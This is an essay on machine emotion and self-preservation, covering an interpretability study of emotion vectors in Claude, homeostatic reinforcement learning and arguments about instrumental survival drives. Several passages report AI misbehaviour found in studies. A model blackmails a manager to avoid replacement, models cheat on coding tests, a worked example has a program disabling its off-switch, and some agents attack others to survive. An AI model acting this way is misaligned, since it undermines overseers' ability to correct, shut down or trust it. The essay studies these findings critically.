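The same formula gives a simple description of the patients in the gambling task. If we treat each card as complete in itself, the term for the next situation drops out and the value of a deck changes by a · [r − V]. With a learning rate of 1, the value is the result of the last card from that deck, while with a low rate it averages the results of many cards. Bechara and colleagues cite an analysis by Julie Stout, who concluded that patients' choices followed the most recent outcome rather than the whole history. In terms of the formula, their learning rate is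 too high. This shows how someone could know that a deck is bad overall and still find it attractive after a win, though it doesn't show that the brain uses the formula.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaStar have used value functions for years. Patel pointed out that they are harder to train for open-ended reasoning, because a wrong idea halfway through may still lead to the right answer once the model corrects it. Sutskever expects researchers to overcome this. He also thinks pretraining may already supply whatever emotions do for people, though he isn't sure. In his view, a system can do everything without a value function that it can do with one, "just more slowly". If so, an artificial version of emotion would reduce the experience a system needs but would not be strictly necessary for competence. He thinks a more basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people.

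A value function also captures only part of what emotion does. Fear and anger may be equally unpleasant, but fear makes people retreat and anger makes them attack. A single number for how well things are going can't distinguish between them.

### Emotion concepts inside a Claude model

Language models distinguish between such emotions, and the distinction affects their behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and for each had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without naming the emotion.

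As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed patterns that also occurred in emotionally neutral text. The resulting list of numbers, called a vector, served as the model's signature for that emotion.

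These vectors respond to the meaning of a text and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great, has just taken the painkiller Tylenol and wants more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still sounded cheerful. The vectors differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, which are also the main differences psychologists find between human emotions.

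The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations or subtracting them, a technique called steering. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model would otherwise choose half the time would be chosen 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

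The effects on conduct were larger. In a staged scenario, an early version of the model worked as a company's email assistant and learned that another system would replace it and that the manager in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the manager in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. In another experiment, the model had to write programs to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they strongly added it. In at least one case, adding "desperate" led the model to cheat with no visible emotion in what it wrote.

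The model's behaviour depended on the specific emotion as well as how pleasant it was. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely. Adding a little "angry" made it more likely, but adding a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Pleasant emotions could also have bad effects. Adding "loving" made the model more inclined to humour a user who believed that his paintings predicted the future.

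Similar vectors affect how a model identifies emotion in images. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), steering with these vectors changed the emotion a model named in 47 per cent of images on average, but changed its answer about gender in only 2 per cent. Vectors taken from text worked about as well as those taken from images.

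Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would, and that internal representations of the emotion help cause this behaviour. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they list differences from human emotion. Claude has no heartbeat or hormones. It uses the same representations for its own part in a conversation, for the user and for characters in a story. These representations mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, while a person who has had terrible news stays sad even when reading something cheerful.

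The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a program to detect what a character felt from the model's activations, even when the character was hiding it. The program did well on dialogues like those it was trained on. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably picked up accidental features of the dialogues. A lasting emotion could still exist in a form this method misses. The model can also look back at earlier text, so it may not need to keep an emotion continuously active.

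### Function and feeling

This evidence can be read as showing that an emotion is simply the function it performs. On this view, fear is any state that registers a threat and makes escape more attractive, and a machine with such a state is afraid to that extent. Claude would then have fragments of emotion, which would be less stable than a person's emotions and belong less clearly to anyone in particular.

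The other reading is that reproducing the function of emotion without a body leaves out the feeling. Damasio's theory lends this some support because it explains gut feelings as reactions of the body. Seth and Searle argue on more general grounds that running the right program isn't enough. But Damasio also proposes an as-if loop, in which the brain values an option by representing a bodily reaction that isn't happening. If a brain can do this, a machine might do the same with a body it has never had. A defender of the second reading could reply that the brain first learned what to represent from a real body.

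Claude's statements about itself can't show which reading is right, because they depend so much on training. When a user called the model perfect, the version tested right after pretraining replied that it was flattered, while the finished version said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Developers could presumably train the model to give either answer.

Removing the emotion vectors would be a better test of the first reading. If a model without them still passed exams but made choices as bad as EVR's, the vectors would be playing the role that emotion plays in people. If only the tone of its writing changed, they would look more like knowledge about emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues changed the model's choices by weakening single vectors in particular scenarios, but they did not report removing all the vectors and testing the model's general judgement. The first reading would also be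 stronger if researchers found a state that belonged to the assistant and persisted from one task to the next.

Evidence from people could count against the first reading by showing that an emotion's function and its feeling can occur separately. Schneider and Koenigs report conflicting results. In some studies, patients with ventromedial damage described a sharp drop in negative feelings, but in a later one they responded normally when researchers induced different moods. After losing a gamble, one group felt less regret than healthy people and another felt a normal amount. The damage in the first group extended further to the side, which may explain the difference. Patients who decide badly but feel normal regret would show that the feeling is not enough for good judgement. A defender of the first reading could answer that regret after a loss and dread before one have different functions,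 and that these patients have lost only the dread.

The second reading depends on what the body contributes. If people whose brains received almost no signals from their bodies felt much less emotion but decided as well as before, feeling would depend on the body and good judgement would not. Maia and McClelland mention amygdala research in which damage to one part disrupted bodily reactions and damage to another disrupted the control of behaviour. This is evidence that the brain can guide action without the bodily reaction, but it doesn't show whether the feeling survives. If people's feelings remained intact without signals from the body, the lack of a heartbeat would be a weaker reason to deny that a machine could feel. Someone who still held the second reading would then have to identify something else the machine lacks, perhaps a body that can be harmed.

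## Whether the desire to survive can be modelled

Animals have bodies that can be harmed, and mostly behave as if they want to go on living. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that recent years had shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) compares such accounts to campfire ghost stories and asks whether a machine can want anything.

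At least three things could make a machine act to keep itself running. Survival might be an end in itself, as it seems to be for a rabbit that bolts from a fox. It might be an instrumental goal, pursued only for the sake of something else, as a courier maintains a van to deliver parcels. Or the machine might be imitating how people and fictional machines talk about death. Any of these could lead a robot to beg its owner not to switch it off, but its later behaviour would depend on which one was the cause. A robot that treats survival only as a means has no reason to object once its work is done, while one that is imitating will object mainly in situations that resemble the stories it learned from.

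### Survival as an end

To survive, a living body has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and many other variables within certain limits, a process called homeostasis. Some of this regulation is automatic, such as shivering, but a cold animal may also need to find shelter in an unfamiliar place, which no reflex can do. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines homeostasis with reinforcement learning to explain how animals learn such behaviour.

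They call the ideal value of a variable its set point, and they measure the body's distance from its set points by a quantity called the drive, D. An outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose the only variable is body temperature, the set point is 37°C, and the drive is the square of the difference between them. An animal at 35°C has a drive of 2² = 4. If sitting in the sun warms it to 36°C, the drive falls to 1, so the reward is 3. Warming to 37°C brings a further reward of 1, but warming from there to 38°C brings a reward of −1. Sunshine is therefore rewarding when the animal is cold and punishing when it is already warm enough. The animal learns to like sunshine from its effect on the body, so nobody has to program that preference.

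The general formula combines all the variables:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where hᵢ is the current value of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. The example above uses n = 4 and m = 2. If the animal at 35 degrees is also three units short of water, the first degree of warmth brings a reward of only about 0.8, because most of the drive now comes from thirst.

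Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this reward and keeping the body stable are the same task, provided that the learner discounts later rewards. With a discount g, as in a value function, the total reward is

D₀ − (1 − g) · (D₁ + g·D₂ + g²·D₃ + …).

The learner can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping the later drives small. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one. An animal that cooled to 30 degrees and warmed up again would then score as well as one that stayed at 37, although the cold might have killed it.

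A learner of this kind can also learn to counteract a disturbance in advance. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a distinctive signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped on the first day, but the drop faded over eight days as they learned to counteract it when the signal came. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated animal with the homeostatic reward learned the same response. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests using the framework to develop autonomous robots.

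Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose giving machines vulnerable bodies. They complain that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals these are. They argue that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should put self-preservation above its other goals, as living things do. They expect this to make machines work better in a range of environments and to give them some equivalent of feelings.

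The proposed robot's body would use soft robotics, which relies on flexible materials. Engineers have already made soft electronic skin that can detect and locate damage. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that, on this view, feelings signal that something needs repair, so the robot must monitor its own internal state. For example, a warehouse robot might register a tear in its gripper as a departure from a set point and learn to handle sharp-edged boxes more carefully.

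But an agent that regulates a number in memory doesn't thereby have a life to lose. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), simulated agents lose energy at every step and regain it by eating. Their set point is 0, and in one version an agent below −0.7 can't move until a partner feeds it. Yoshida and Man call such a body vulnerable because the worse its condition gets, the harder it is for the agent to improve it. Yet when an agent's energy falls below −1, the program ends the episode and starts another. A programmer could also change the set point to −0.5, and the agents would learn to keep their energy at that lower level. No one could reset a rabbit's limits this way, because they depend on what its cells can survive.

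A machine could also cheat by changing a number in its memory. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) describes a chess robot designed to maximise its win counter, and says the robot could increase the counter without playing. Similarly, a robot rewarded for a normal temperature reading might tamper with its thermometer.

A physical body partly answers the objection, because a robot with a torn gripper really is damaged and one that fails to recharge really does stop. But its makers still decide which kinds of damage count, and they can load a backup of its weights into a new body. Someone who thinks, like Seth, that consciousness depends on being alive would say the robot also needs a metabolism. The objection therefore matters for whether the machine feels anything. It is much weaker as an argument against modelling the function of the desire to survive, because even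 a simple program with a homeostatic reward can learn to seek what it needs to keep running and to prepare for threats.

### Survival as a means

Omohundro is better known for arguing that a machine would protect itself without being rewarded for it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. One of these drives is self-protection. For example, a robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily, but that some members of his audiences have angrily rejected it.

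The argument assumes that the machine maximises expected value, which means it multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Omohundro thinks advanced systems will come to behave this way because the alternatives waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without being better off. A system that could examine and improve itself would have a reason to remove such faults.

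Suppose a program is cataloguing a library. A finished catalogue is worth 100 to it, and an unfinished one is worth nothing. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch the program off before it finishes, so carrying on is worth

0.8 × 100 = 80.

It could instead disable the switch first, which would reduce the risk to 1 per cent but cost 5 in lost time:

0.99 × 100 − 5 = 94.

The program therefore disables the switch, although it assigns no value to its own existence. This self-protection is conditional. If disabling the switch carried a penalty of 25, the program would leave it alone, and after finishing the catalogue it would gain nothing by staying on.

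The designer can also make the program value a shutdown by its owner as highly as a finished catalogue. Carrying on would then be worth 100 and disabling the switch only 95. The designer would have to choose this value carefully, because a program that valued shutdown more than the catalogue would have a reason to get itself shut down.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and Zador argue that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to survive. Animals have a survival instinct, they say, because natural selection favoured it. Intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't supply them. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so for them "intelligence and survival are decoupled".

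This is a good reason not to expect a machine to value survival as an end unless someone designed it to, but it does not rebut Omohundro's argument. LeCun and Zador write that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and Omohundro's argument starts from such a goal. Staying on would help the library program achieve its goal even though the program has no evolutionary history.

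The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a more serious difficulty in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent machine called Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. To represent this ignorance, he gives every way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia would like it, without favouring any outcome in advance. Given any two actions, she is then equally likely to prefer either, so if one protects her and the other doesn't, she has an even chance of protecting herself. The library program disables its switch only because it gets nothing from a world in which it is off, whereas a Sia with random desires might prefer a world in which she is off to any other.

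Gallow does find three weaker tendencies. Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, often more likely to preserve her present desires, and more likely to keep further choices open. To illustrate the third, suppose she is offered five prizes one at a time, and the game ends when she takes one. She will take the first only if she likes it best of the five, so the probability that she waits is four in five.

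Gallow shows that this tendency need not favour survival, even though a machine that has ceased to exist has no further choices. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing can lead to many more choices, so she is more likely to play than not, despite a one-in-six chance of dying. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, also dispute the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require it.

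Gallow's result counts strongly against the claim that rationality alone leads to self-protection. It counts less against Omohundro's argument about actual machines, because developers train systems to finish tasks rather than choosing goals at random, and a system can't finish a task while it is switched off. Gallow accepts that such training could make a desire to do the task more likely, but he sets the point aside to examine the general case. He also asks why an intelligent machine must have desires at all. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board, so it can't act to protect its power supply.

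### Survival as imitation

A language model with neither kind of goal could still talk like a creature that wants to live. Its training data contain many accounts of people, and some of machines, facing death. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL tells the astronaut who is shutting it down that it is afraid. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* notes that HAL appears to want to preserve itself, or at least performs that desire very convincingly. A model that has learned to continue such scenes could give the same performance. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) judges self-preservation only "weakly plausible" on this evidence, because role-play or instruction-following could also explain the behaviour.

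Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for survival behaviour in simulated agents that had no explicit instruction to survive. Eight language models controlled agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 by reaching a food source. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The instructions stated that an agent without energy would die and disappear from the world.

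In one experiment, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere, so winning an attack could give an agent only about twenty more steps of life. In another, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from the north, either by a safe route or through poison that they said would soon kill it. They counted how often the agent complied.

| Model | Attacked (%) | Attacked when told it was a game (%) | Complied, safe route (%) | Complied, poison (%) |
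|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that all the models showed some survival-oriented behaviour, which they attribute to the reasoning about survival in human writing. But they treat fighting, sharing and reproducing as different survival strategies, so almost any sensible behaviour would count as one. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. Three models always obeyed the order to enter the poison.

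The samples are also very small. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the published averages and spreads fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o therefore seems to have attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six after the researchers added a sentence saying that it was a player in a simulation game. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large between two sets of six trials would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

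Even if the change was real, it has two plausible explanations. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked out of a genuine survival instinct, which the word "game" suppressed by making the danger seem unreal, just as people stop panicking when they learn that a fire alarm is only a drill. But only the description differed between the two versions, while the agent's energy and the rules for losing it stayed the same. We would also expect the change if the model was continuing a survival story in one version and a story about a game in the other.

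The poison experiment has a similar problem. Agents that obeyed got about half as far north as those on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, even an agent that cared only about the task had reason to turn back, because it would have died before fetching the treasure.

Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the behaviour comes from genuine goals or from sophisticated pattern matching. They replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording and found similar behaviour, but the instructions still said that agents could die. A stronger test would present the same rules as a puzzle about keeping a counter above zero, without mentioning life or death. This should remove most imitation of survival stories. Researchers could also give the agent a task and see whether it still protected the counter after finishing, to separate survival as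 an end from survival as a means. Neither test would show whether the agent felt anything.

### Whether adult competence needs it

Much of what an adult does at work has no obvious connection with staying alive. GPT-5 reached adult level in mathematics without a body to keep alive, and there is no sign that it would have done better with one. People with a terminal illness can still give excellent advice, and firefighters risk their lives because they are good at their jobs.

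Adults have to look after themselves, if only so that they can work the next day. A machine can do the same if it treats its own upkeep as a means to doing its job. A delivery robot needs to recharge because it can't deliver parcels with a flat battery, but it can recharge without caring about its own survival.

Man and Damasio's question about whose goals a machine has is harder to answer. An adult often has to decide what matters without instructions, and emotion seems to help by signalling how well things are going. Such a signal has to measure progress towards some goal, but the goal needn't be the machine's own survival. A nurse's goal, for example, may be a patient's recovery.

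In Yoshida and Man's experiments, a desire to maintain oneself was not enough to produce concern for anyone else. An agent with access to food did not learn to feed its partner when its only reward came from its own energy, even if it could observe how hungry the partner was. It learned to share when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner).

This formula does not require the first term. An agent with only the second term would have a reason to keep itself going for as long as its partner needed it. Yoshida and Man did not test such an agent, so how well it would learn is uncertain.

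Man and Damasio may still be right that a machine with needs of its own would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Developers could test this by training two otherwise identical robots, one with a homeostatic reward and one that maintains itself only so that it can work, and giving both a job in a place new to both.
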